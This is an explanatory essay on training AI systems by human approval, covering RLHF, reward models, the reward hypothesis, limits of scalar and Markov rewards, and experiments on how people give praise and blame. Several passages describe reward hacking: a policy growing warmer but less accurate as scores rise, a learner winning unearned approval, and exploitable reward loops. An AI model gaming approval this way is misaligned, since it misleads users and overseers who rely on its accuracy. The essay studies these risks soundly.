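# Learning from human approval: can an AI absorb complex feedback from its teachers?

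## What it means to train a machine by approval

Training by approval means shaping an AI system's behaviour through the favourable and unfavourable reactions of people who watch it work or talk with it. These people may be trainers standing beside a robot, paid raters reading pairs of answers, or ordinary users with a thumbs-up button. All of them are teachers in the broad sense that their reactions train the system, which is the learner. The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing's "child machine" of 1950, and in 2012 people were still arguing over whether anyone could raise an AI the way parents raise a child. Developers of chat assistants now routinely train on approval. It is still unclear how much of what teachers care about gets through to the learner, since the usual methods give it one number at a time.

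Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant to draft a letter telling her newly widowed neighbour which forms to file. The draft gets every form and deadline right. The woman replies that it is correct, but too blunt for somebody who buried her husband last week.

She conveys a lot in that reply. The facts should stay, but the tone should be gentler. She also gives a reason that concerns the reader, so a sensible person would gather that the same letter could go to the neighbour's solicitor as it stands.

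Now suppose she presses thumbs-down instead. The developer's log records a −1 for the whole letter. A user who had caught a wrong deadline would have left the same −1. If the developer trains on it, everything in the letter becomes a little less likely next time, including the correct deadlines as well as the curt sentences, and the signal doesn't indicate how to improve the letter. Feedback that rates an action without specifying a better one is called evaluative feedback. A single number used as the training signal is called a scalar reward.

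*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) also warns designers that button labels such as "Like" and "Dislike" can draw users' attention to an answer's looks or usefulness and away from other faults. Few people press the buttons at all. In a chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions, against 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. It identified repeats only by their similar wording to the previous message, so some of those users may have wanted another version. Even so, users seem to express most of their displeasure without pressing the button.

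### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by trial and error, guided by reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains this with a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F. The state, s, is the current temperature. The action, a, is to switch the heater on or off. The reward, r, is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy, π, is the learner's rule for choosing actions in each state. An untrained thermostat switches the heater more or less at random. Over many rounds of acting, collecting reward and adjusting its policy, it gradually learns a sensible rule, such as "on whenever the room is below 70°F".

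Reward covers only one step, but a good action often brings reward later, so the theory adds a quantity called value. V(s) is the total reward the learner can expect from state s onwards if it keeps to its current policy. Q(s, a) is the same total when the learner starts with action a and follows its policy afterwards. V(s) is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can shrink later rewards, but the example below leaves it at 1. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than what the learner would do on average.

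Suppose the room is at 67° with two steps left. Each step warms the room by one degree if the heater is on and cools it by one degree if it is off. A step gives a reward of 1 if the room ends it between 68° and 72°. Switching the heater on brings the room to 68° and earns 1. If the thermostat then tosses a coin to choose its next action, it has an even chance of earning another 1, so Q for switching on is 1.5. Switching the heater off brings the room to 66°, which is too cold to reach 68° in the one remaining step, so Q for switching off is 0. The table compares this coin-tossing policy with a trained one that always heats a room below 70°.

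| At 67°, two steps left | Coin-tossing policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Q(67°, on) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Q(67°, off) | 0 | 0 |
| V(67°) | 0.75 | 2 |
| A(67°, on) | +0.75 | 0 |
| A(67°, off) | −0.75 | −2 |

The right action is the same in both columns and earns the same immediate reward. But its advantage falls to zero once the learner takes it every time, and the advantage of the wrong action drops from −0.75 to −2. These changes matter a good deal when the reward comes from a person.

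### When the reward comes from a person

In a video game, the game engine computes the score automatically, and the same move in the same situation always earns the same points. Human judgement takes more time and is less consistent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a learner may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes it impractical for a person to reward every step. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe an experiment in which a trainer's button delivered +0.5 or −0.5 directly as reward. The learner acquired useful policies while the trainer was consistent and worse ones when the trainer was not.

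When a trainer watches a game character jump over a skull and presses "good", the press could mean several things. The trainer may be rating that one move, which makes the press a reward, or judging where the move leads, which is closer to Q. The trainer may also be pleased because the character usually runs into the skull, in which case the press expresses an advantage. This last kind of feedback is policy-dependent, meaning it changes with how well the learner has been behaving, even for the same action.

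A teacher who praises improvement will praise the thermostat for switching on at 67° at first, then stop once it does so every time. If the algorithm treats the presses as reward and silence as zero reward, the incentive for the correct action disappears just when the learner has mastered it. Zhang and colleagues cite tests with simulated feedback in which an algorithm's success depended critically on whether it made the right assumption about the feedback it received.

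### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Christiano and colleagues reduced the need for human feedback by training a second model to stand in for the teacher. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which predicts the score a person would give. The learner then practised using the reward model's scores while contractors continued to compare new pairs. People judged less than 1% of the learner's interactions. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that seems hard to specify in a hand-written reward function.

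Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) now usually refers to the version used for language models. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. Lambert describes the procedure as follows.

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on example exchanges, roughly 10,000 in the classic recipe, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the page.
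2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
3. Developers train a reward model on many such choices (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts). It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number.
4. The language model answers a further set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score higher. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model holds the process in check.

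The link between choices and scores in step 3 is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt (A here does not mean the advantage), and r is the reward model's score. The function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

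Suppose the model gives a gentle version of the neighbour's letter a score of 2.0 and the blunt version 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the gentle letter 82% of the time. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the rater picks the gentle letter and 1.70 if the rater picks the blunt one, in which case training pushes the two scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which would lower the prediction to 79%.

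Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, because only the difference counts, so you can't tell from a comparison whether both letters were good or both were dreadful. The strength of a rater's preference tends to be lost as well. Lambert notes that some early projects had raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each rating to a choice of one answer over the other before training the reward model.

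In the loop, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is one action. There is usually no next state, so Q is the score, and the advantage is the score minus the average for the learner's answers to that prompt. If its letters to the neighbour average 0.5, the gentle one, which scored 2, has an advantage of 1.5. That advantage applies to the whole letter, and the score alone doesn't show which sentences earned it. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment.

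A learner trained this way can pick up more than one quality. The reward model reads the prompt together with the answer, so in principle it can score gentleness highly when the prompt mentions a funeral and ignore it when the prompt is about a parking permit. Lambert describes reward models as compressing complex features of the data into a form that training can use, though it is fair to doubt whether enough survives the compression.

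Developers no longer use only RLHF after a model has learned to predict text. For mathematics and code, they rely heavily on rewards based on what a program can check, such as whether the final answer is right. Lambert says RLHF contributes mainly to style and to preferences that are hard to quantify. The letter to the neighbour is an example, since no program can check whether it is kind enough.

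### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who ask whether a machine can learn from approval may be asking whether the signal can convey what the teacher means, whether the learner can infer that meaning from the signal, or whether what it learns holds up where no teacher is watching. A system can do well at one of these and fail at the next. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) similarly divides training into separate phases for eliciting preferences, inferring a reward and optimising the policy.

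No learner, however capable, could recover the neighbour's grief from one thumbs-down on the blunt letter, because the signal doesn't contain it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) calls pairwise comparison "a very limited way to provide feedback" and adds that current RLHF often leaves out context (the teacher's background, the task, and the point the conversation has reached). But developers train on thousands of judgements, and a pattern across many letters can hold information that no single press does. The relevant evidence is therefore mathematical work on what scores can determine in principle, and experiments that replace the single score with several scores or with sentences.

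Suppose instead that the signal is the woman's full sentence. The learner can still draw the wrong lesson, for instance by adding condolences to every letter. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions that it should be vegan. The correction helps that user but would be a harmful lesson about pasta recipes in general, so the researchers had a second model filter out feedback that would not apply to everyone asking the same question. The remark about the letter is an intermediate case, because it applies whoever is asking, but only to letters for bereaved readers. Even noticing feedback in conversation is hard. The better of two detectors in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reached 81% accuracy on one test set but 42% on another where feedback was more frequent, and there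 it missed nearly two thirds of the feedback. Newer models may well do better. Studies of how people give praise and blame are relevant to inference, because a learner that misjudges its teachers' habits will misread them. Experiments in which one person trains an agent live are relevant too.

Training by approval can also affect behaviour that nobody rates. If raters reward a warm opening paragraph and seldom check the deadlines below it, a policy trained on their choices could become warmer and less accurate while its scores keep rising. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting fresh comparisons throughout training kept their learner from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This is encouraging, but it required the teachers to keep watching. Evidence about unrated behaviour comes from the records of deployed systems and from tests in which a learner wins approval it has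 not earned. The comparison with raising a child also applies, because parents hope their approval will shape what a child does when they are not there.

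## Theory: what a single number can and cannot tell a learner

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed teaching his child machine partly through punishments, which would make it less likely to repeat what it had just done, and rewards, which would make it more likely to. He argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments.

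Turing imagined a child who has to learn the poem "Casabianca" by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no". Suppose the child knows about 1,000 words, any of which could come next. Each well-chosen question rules out half the remaining words, so finding one word takes ten questions (2¹⁰ is 1,024). The first line has seven words, so it takes 70 questions. If half the answers are "no", the child receives 35 blows while learning that line.

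Turing concluded that a teacher also needs "unemotional" channels. The teacher could use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, then give much of the instruction through those orders. Proudfoot's *Child machines* describes an earlier machine of Turing's that started with an unfinished program. A "pleasure" signal made tentative instructions permanent, and a "pain" signal cancelled them. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. But this is weak evidence against reward and punishment, because Turing's method included leaving the pain signal on continuously, and he thought the method too unlike the way anyone teaches a child.

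### Counting in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits.

| What the teacher sends | Number of options | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 2 | 1 |
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or no press | 3 | 1.6 |
| A rating from one to five | 5 | 2.3 |
| One of a million possible short replies | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |

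By a conservative estimate, a user could type a million different comments about a letter. One comment can therefore carry about as much information as twenty thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

Real feedback buttons usually carry less information than the maximum because users don't choose the options equally often. If 95% of presses are thumbs-up, each press carries only 0.29 bits on average, since the learner could usually have guessed it. In the software developers' chat tool where users rated 0.6% of turns, the ratings carried at most about 0.06 bits per turn, even counting silence as a signal.

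These figures measure only how much a message could convey, so a long reply may still be useless. A single number could convey a detailed message if the teacher and learner agreed on a code in which, for example, 417 means "correct, but too blunt for a widow". Standard reinforcement learning has no such code. It treats reward as an amount to increase, so 417 would be slightly better than 416.

### Why a learner with prior knowledge needs fewer bits

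At ten bits a word, a learner that had to discover a 200-word letter from nothing would need 2,000 bits. But feedback to a language model only has to select among ideas the model has already learned. Before anyone rates it, the model can write both blunt and gentle letters, and it has been trained on a great deal of text about bereavement.

Suppose the model has eight equally likely guesses about what was wrong with the letter to the neighbour, such as its tone, its length or the order of the forms. Three yes-or-no answers, or three bits, are enough to find the right guess, provided each answer rules out half of those that remain. If the right guess is "too blunt for a widow" and the model already gives it a probability of one half, it needs only one bit. In general, the number of bits needed is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the right guess beforehand. A teacher who presses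 the wrong button one time in ten conveys at most 0.53 bits per press, so three bits take about six presses instead of three.

This probably explains how RLHF changes a model so much with so little feedback. One choice on each of the 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model would give at most 33,000 bits, or about four kilobytes, the size of a 700-word text file. Several choices per prompt would multiply that, but the total would still be tiny compared with the text the model had already been trained on.

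Turing pictured the child's brain as a new notebook with "lots of blank sheets", so his pupil would have started with far less. But he expected the work to get easier. Proudfoot quotes his hope for a "snowball effect", in which the more a machine has learned, the more easily it learns other things. He also thought a pupil would come to recognise the schoolmaster's angry expressions, and the schoolmaster would then no longer need the cane.

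Selection can only choose among ideas the model already has. If the neighbour's family keeps a mourning custom that the model has never encountered, a thumbs-down can't add it. The rated examples also have to include cases where the remaining ideas lead to different letters. "Be gentle with the bereaved" and "be gentle with everyone" lead to the same letter to the neighbour, so a thousand ratings of such letters can't show the learner which rule the teacher holds, though a single rating of a letter to the solicitor might.

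### The reward hypothesis

Even if a teacher had unlimited time to press buttons, a single number might not be able to represent what the teacher wants. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, observes that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", and much of the later argument is about that definition.

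*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes a different claim with a similar name. It suggests that intelligence and its associated abilities arise because they help an agent maximise reward. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty utensils, handle them without breaking them, predict mess from what people say, and persuade small children to make less of it. No one would need to reward these abilities separately. The paper's best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that found new opening sequences in Go when its only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game.

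The claim assumes a rich environment and a very capable learner, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience the learner would need. This is a large gap for training by approval, because human judgements are slower to collect than AlphaZero's wins. Silver and colleagues answer the worry that reward is too poor a signal by pointing out that a learner can also use its other observations, for instance to predict what will happen next. The reward then doesn't have to teach everything by itself, just as it doesn't when the learner has prior knowledge.

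A learner can also become capable without coming to care about the right things. Silver and colleagues imagine a system that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects and ends up understanding tides or building a corporation. They use this example to suggest that even a trivial reward could produce general intelligence. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) find the example alarming and compare it to the thought experiment of a superintelligent machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. If the reward were user approval, the same argument would predict a learner that is very good at getting approval but not necessarily accurate.

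### Where weighted sums fail

Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues object that a weighted sum rules out some sensible choices. For example, three drafts of the neighbour's letter could each get one score from 0 to 10 for accuracy and another for gentleness.

| Draft | Accuracy | Gentleness | Equal weights | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Worse score |
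|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but cruel | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Kind but wrong | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Mediocre | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Many people would send the mediocre draft, since the other two could do real harm, but no weighted sum of accuracy and gentleness ranks it first. If accuracy has weight w and gentleness has weight 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, the cruel draft scores 10w and the wrong one scores 10(1 − w). At least one of these scores is always 5 or more, and the mediocre draft always scores 4.

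The rule "choose the draft whose worse score is highest" does pick the balanced draft, and it also gives each draft a single number (0, 0 and 4). Adding the square roots of the scores works too, with totals of 3.2, 3.2 and 4. So the problem here is with weighted sums, and a single number can still rank the drafts as the teacher would. A reward model doesn't have to add qualities in fixed proportions, and it could learn to give a low score to any letter that fails badly on either quality.

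A weighted sum can choose a compromise, and equal weights would have chosen the third draft if it had scored 6 on both qualities. An option is unbeaten if no other is at least as good on every quality and better on one. A weighted sum still rejects an unbeaten option that falls below a straight line drawn between two others. The third draft, at (4, 4), is below (5, 5), the midpoint between the cruel draft and the wrong one. Vamplew and colleagues describe such options as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of all unbeaten options.

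Vamplew and colleagues also discuss strict priorities, such as a rule that accuracy always comes first and gentleness only breaks ties. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the weighted sum 11 × accuracy + gentleness follows this rule, because any gain in accuracy outweighs any gain in gentleness. If scores can take any value, one draft's lead in accuracy can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed weight is large enough for every case. They note that no other way of computing a single number will reproduce this ordering either.

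Developers often settle for something looser. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains agents that search for documents to answer questions. It scores both the answer and the agent's progress in finding the right material from 0 to 1, then adds a quarter of the progress score to the answer score. An answer that scores 1 therefore always outranks one that scores 0. But an answer that scores 0.4 after a perfect search totals 0.65 and outranks one that scores 0.5 after a useless search. Good answers don't have strict priority under this scheme, though it may be a sensible compromise for training.

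### When scores accumulate

The comparison so far concerns one letter at a time. If a learner writes ten letters and the scores are added up, ten mediocre drafts total 40 for accuracy and 40 for gentleness. Five accurate but cruel drafts and five gentle but wrong ones total 50 for each. A learner told to maximise the lower total would therefore write a mix of cruel and wrong letters, but one told to maximise the lower score of each letter would not. Totals make more sense for a robot that divides its day between two chores. The teacher has to decide which goal applies.

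The goal defined on totals causes a deeper problem for standard reinforcement learning, which normally uses a Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a goal combining several expected totals can be expressed as a single Markov reward only if it amounts to a weighted sum. "Maximise the worse total" therefore can't be expressed this way, except where the same quality is always the worse one. Intuitively, the best next action may depend on earlier ones. After a cruel but correct letter, the gentleness total is lower, so the next letter should be kind, but a Markov reward can't take the earlier letter into account.

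Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every possible policy exactly as the goal does. A weaker test would require only that one particular policy rank highest. If that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for anything else passes this test. They prefer the stricter test because learners in complex environments seldom find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

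Adding memory can help. If the state includes the running totals, the learner's reward can be the change in the worse total. The learner then gets 0 for a first letter that scores (10, 0) and 10 for a second that scores (0, 10), and these rewards add up to the final worse total, 10. This works for comparing the totals the learner actually reaches, but not for comparing expected totals, averaged over everything that might happen, because the theorem still applies when the state includes the running totals.

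In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found that some goals cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which ignores earlier steps, even when there are no separate qualities to balance. They imagine a designer, Alice, who must use rewards to convey a task to a learner, Bob. In one example, Bob moves around a grid and may choose any direction, but must always move in that direction. No Markov reward makes those policies, and only those, the best.

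For example, suppose a letter's opening and closing can each be formal or warm, and the teacher accepts either style as long as the two match. If someone scores the opening and closing separately and adds the scores, the two matching letters must have the same combined score as the two mismatched ones, because each pair contains one formal opening, one warm opening, one formal closing and one warm closing. The matching letters therefore can't both score higher than the mismatched ones. This problem disappears if the scorer can see the opening when scoring the closing, or gives the whole letter one score, as a reward model does. It could return in a long conversation if a teacher rated each answer by itself but cared about consistency across all of them.

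Abel and colleagues looked for such cases by generating random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no reward that would single them out. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports failure when none does. These results assume that the environment is finite and that Alice knows exactly how it works. The second assumption matters because, as they show, a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both.

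### Which goals a reward can express

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to specify exactly when the hypothesis is true. They define a goal as preferences among possible histories (sequences of observations and actions) and among gambles over those histories. Under their definitions, a Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

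1. **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** A person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. **Independence.** Mixing the same third prospect into both options, with the same probability, does not change which one the person prefers.
4. **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
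5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four axioms come from the theory of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed for choices under risk. They guarantee a reward that can depend on the whole history. With the fifth added, the reward no longer has to depend on that history. Under the fifth axiom, an extra step may shrink a preference but not reverse it. The letter with matching styles violates this axiom, because a warm closing is better after a warm opening and worse after a formal one.

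Bowling and colleagues use the example of an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A single reward can express all three aims if the designer's trade-offs between them satisfy the axioms. A designer who will accept no added risk of a crash for any gain in speed violates the continuity axiom, because no gamble between a faster trip and a crash is as good to them as an ordinary trip.

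Hard limits can also violate independence. Suppose a developer wants letters to be as gentle as possible, provided their average accuracy is at least 5. Policy A averages 5 for accuracy and 2 for gentleness. Policy B averages 4 and 9, so it fails the limit and the developer prefers A. Now mix each policy with a third that averages 10 and 5 and writes half the letters in each mixture. The mixture with A averages 7.5 and 3.5, and the mixture with B averages 7 and 7. Both meet the limit and the second is gentler, so the developer's preference reverses. This could be a defect in the goal or in the axiom, but many sensible safety rules have this form, so it is hard to dismiss the goal as irrational.

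Completeness may be the most doubtful axiom for human teachers. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up goals whose values are incomparable or share no common measure. Some people feel unable to rank justice against mercy, which is different from finding them equally good. If such a rater must choose between two answers, the learner receives a ranking the rater doesn't hold.

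Psychologists have shown that people often violate these axioms when they choose. Bowling and colleagues respond that having a goal is different from how one behaves when pursuing it, and that their result concerns goals that can be rationally expressed. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it is less help to a learner trained on approval, which has to work out the teacher's goal from the teacher's behaviour.

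### A number for ranking and a number for teaching

These arguments concern two uses of a number. It can rank outcomes, so that the learner can tell which of two finished letters is better, and it can convey the teacher's judgement to the learner. If a passenger has consistent preferences about taxi rides, a single number can rank every ride. But the learner can't tell from two stars out of five whether the passenger objected to the speed or the delay. Someone who can't rank justice against mercy can't give such a number at all, but can still explain in words what each of them requires.

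Turing objected to the number as a means of communication, and his objection would hold even if the reward hypothesis were true. The arguments from strict priorities and incomparable values are objections to the ranking, and sending the learner more information wouldn't answer them. Abel and colleagues ask whether Alice can choose a reward that makes the right behaviour best for Bob. They deliberately leave aside how he learns from it, so their positive results don't show that she could teach him with a reasonable number of button presses. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who sees more than the learner does. For example, the woman who asked for the letter knows her neighbour, and her reward could reflect that knowledge perfectly without conveying it to the learner.

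Vamplew and colleagues raise both kinds of objection. Besides their point about strict priorities, they argue that a learner needs separate scores in case its goals change. With equal weights, the cruel draft and the wrong draft both score 5. If the developer later decides that accuracy should count for 0.7, a learner that kept the separate scores can immediately revise the totals to 7 and 3, but one that received only the totals needs new ratings. They conclude that rewards should be vectors (several numbers given together), and that a single number is just a vector with one entry.

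That is a good reason to collect more than one number from teachers, but a learner still has to choose one letter to send. It could receive separate scores for accuracy and gentleness, or the woman's whole sentence, and then use a single number to compare its next drafts.

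## Experiments on people: how teachers give praise and blame

A learner that gets numerical feedback from people needs some assumption about how they use the numbers. Standard reinforcement learning treats the numbers like points in a video game, where each move has a fixed score, points are given for something the player has already done, and more points are always better. Several groups of researchers have tested these assumptions by asking people to teach a virtual dog, a simulated robot or a real robot, and recording how they taught. The participants' feedback differed from game points in all three ways.

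### Praise for things that haven't happened yet

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants dragged the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, with any value from −1 to 1. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it. The researchers told participants that they could only give feedback, not tell Sophie what to do.

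Many of them tried to tell it anyway. Fifteen of the 18 sent positive messages about the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of the robot. The robot had done nothing with the empty object that deserved praise, so Thomaz and colleagues took these messages to mean something like "use this next". For eight people, fewer than half of the messages about objects were about the one Sophie had last used.

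The learning algorithm ignored which object people clicked on and credited every message to what had just happened. If Sophie had just put down the eggs when someone praised the bowl, the praise made Sophie more likely to put down the eggs again. Several participants noticed that clicking on objects "didn't seem to work", and many stopped doing it.

Participants also praised much more than they criticised. On average 69.8% of their messages were positive, and most people already leaned this way in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Some said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. But it didn't visibly react to criticism, so people may also have stopped criticising it because it seemed to ignore them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, a learner couldn't take a positive average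 as a sign that it was doing well.

All but one of the participants still taught the task successfully. In a kitchen with five objects, a learner can evidently learn a task despite misreading feedback, though the misreading may waste a lot of the teacher's effort.

### The same step, praised and punished

A teacher who judges an action against the learner's usual behaviour gives policy-dependent feedback. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people give feedback this way. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones.

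Each participant learned at the start that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares. Alright dogs avoided the green but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats), with "do nothing" at zero.

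The researchers scripted each dog to walk its usual route twice and take the detour on the third walk. The first step of that third walk was therefore the same for everyone, and only the dog's earlier walks differed.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | What the detour amounts to | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | An improvement | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | No change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
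| Good | A decline | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step after bad behaviour and punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed from each of the other two groups by a statistically significant amount, but those two did not differ significantly from each other. Each person trained only one kind of dog, so the study doesn't show individual teachers changing their feedback. But it rules out the simplest interpretation, that a step has a fixed value which every teacher reports.

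Suppose one teacher reacted like each of the three groups in turn as a dog improved. A learner that treated feedback as reward would receive about +10 for the detour early on and about −18 later, and would average these into a mildly negative value for the detour. But the teacher would have meant the early praise as "better than before" and the later blame as "now do better still".

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage is a good model of such feedback, and they built a learning algorithm called COACH on it. Their data fit the model only roughly. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage of the detour is zero, yet people punished the dog for taking it. These people were probably also comparing the dog's route with the one they had been asked to teach, or losing patience because the dog wasn't improving.

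### Reward as a message

If people treat reward as a message about what is right, they have little reason to worry about how the rewards add up. Ho, Cushman and colleagues used this idea to find out what people think they are doing when they reward a learner (*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, 2019).

Ho and colleagues describe an owner who gives her dog a biscuit for every step along the path to the house. If the house is four steps away, a dog that walks straight there earns four biscuits. But a dog that keeps stepping forward and back earns a biscuit every second step for as long as it likes, without going in. They call this loop a positive reward cycle. The owner can remove it by rewarding only arrival at the house, or by punishing each backward step enough to cancel the biscuit. An owner who thinks of biscuits as incentives ought to do one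 or the other.

In the first experiment, 39 Mechanical Turk workers rated isolated steps by 24 different dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dogs were supposed to follow a path into a house and stay out of a garden. Participants rated each step on a slider that ran from a shock through scolding and praise to treats. Ho and colleagues also asked whether a dog would like certain mixtures, such as two scoldings and two praises, better than nothing at all. The researchers used these answers to identify loops on the grid that would earn a dog feedback the participant considered better than nothing. Thirty-six of the 39 participants had created at least one such loop.

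Eighty more people repeated the task with different labels. One group chose among physical treatments (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit) and the other among degrees of scolding and praise. In the first group, 36 of 40 people created a loop, as did 35 of 40 in the second, so people used physical and verbal rewards in much the same way.

A learner that reads feedback as a message doesn't add up biscuits. It asks which goal would make the teacher react as she did, using Bayes' rule:

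P(goal | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the dog thinks it equally likely that the owner wants it to go into the house or to stay on the path. She scolds it for stepping back along the path. If she reacts wrongly one time in ten, the probability of a scolding is 0.9 if she wants the dog in the house and 0.1 if she wants it on the path. The dog should now be 90% sure that she wants it in the house, and a second scolding would raise that to almost 99%.

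Feedback works only if the learner knows what the teacher means by it. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, the pattern Ho and colleagues had predicted. Another 16 mostly rewarded any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before the whole route. A learner that took their praise to mean "this was the right step" would conclude that walking away from the house was correct.

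A sceptic could say that these teachers did intend the biscuits as incentives but failed to foresee the loops, since few people would expect a real dog to pace back and forth for an hour to collect biscuits. Ho and colleagues tried to address this objection with later experiments in which teachers worked with one learner over time, including learners that exploited the rewards, and they report the same strong bias towards communication throughout. The dispute matters less to someone designing a learner than to a psychologist, because a system that maximises total reward will go wrong whether its teachers were sending messages or setting careless incentives.

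People also seem to expect punishment to carry a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to be as effective as a harmful one. A learner that responded only to the size of a penalty would have little reason to change its behaviour after a harmless one.

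### Delay and tapering

People take time to react, and MacGlashan and colleagues give a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds between an event and the feedback on it. This delay hardly matters for a chat assistant that has finished its answer. But the robot in their paper chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more decisions by the time a person pressed a button. A learner that attributes the feedback to its latest action will usually pick the wrong one.

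Matching each press with what the learner was doing a fraction of a second earlier helps when the teacher reacts slowly, but it makes matters worse when the teacher is praising the bowl that the robot is about to pick up. Without other clues, a learner can't tell late feedback from early guidance.

People also tend to give less feedback as training goes on. They may be getting tired, or they may see less need to praise what the learner already does well. Fatigue can't easily explain the virtual-dog results, because every participant had sat through the same number of walks, yet people rewarded one kind of dog and punished the others.

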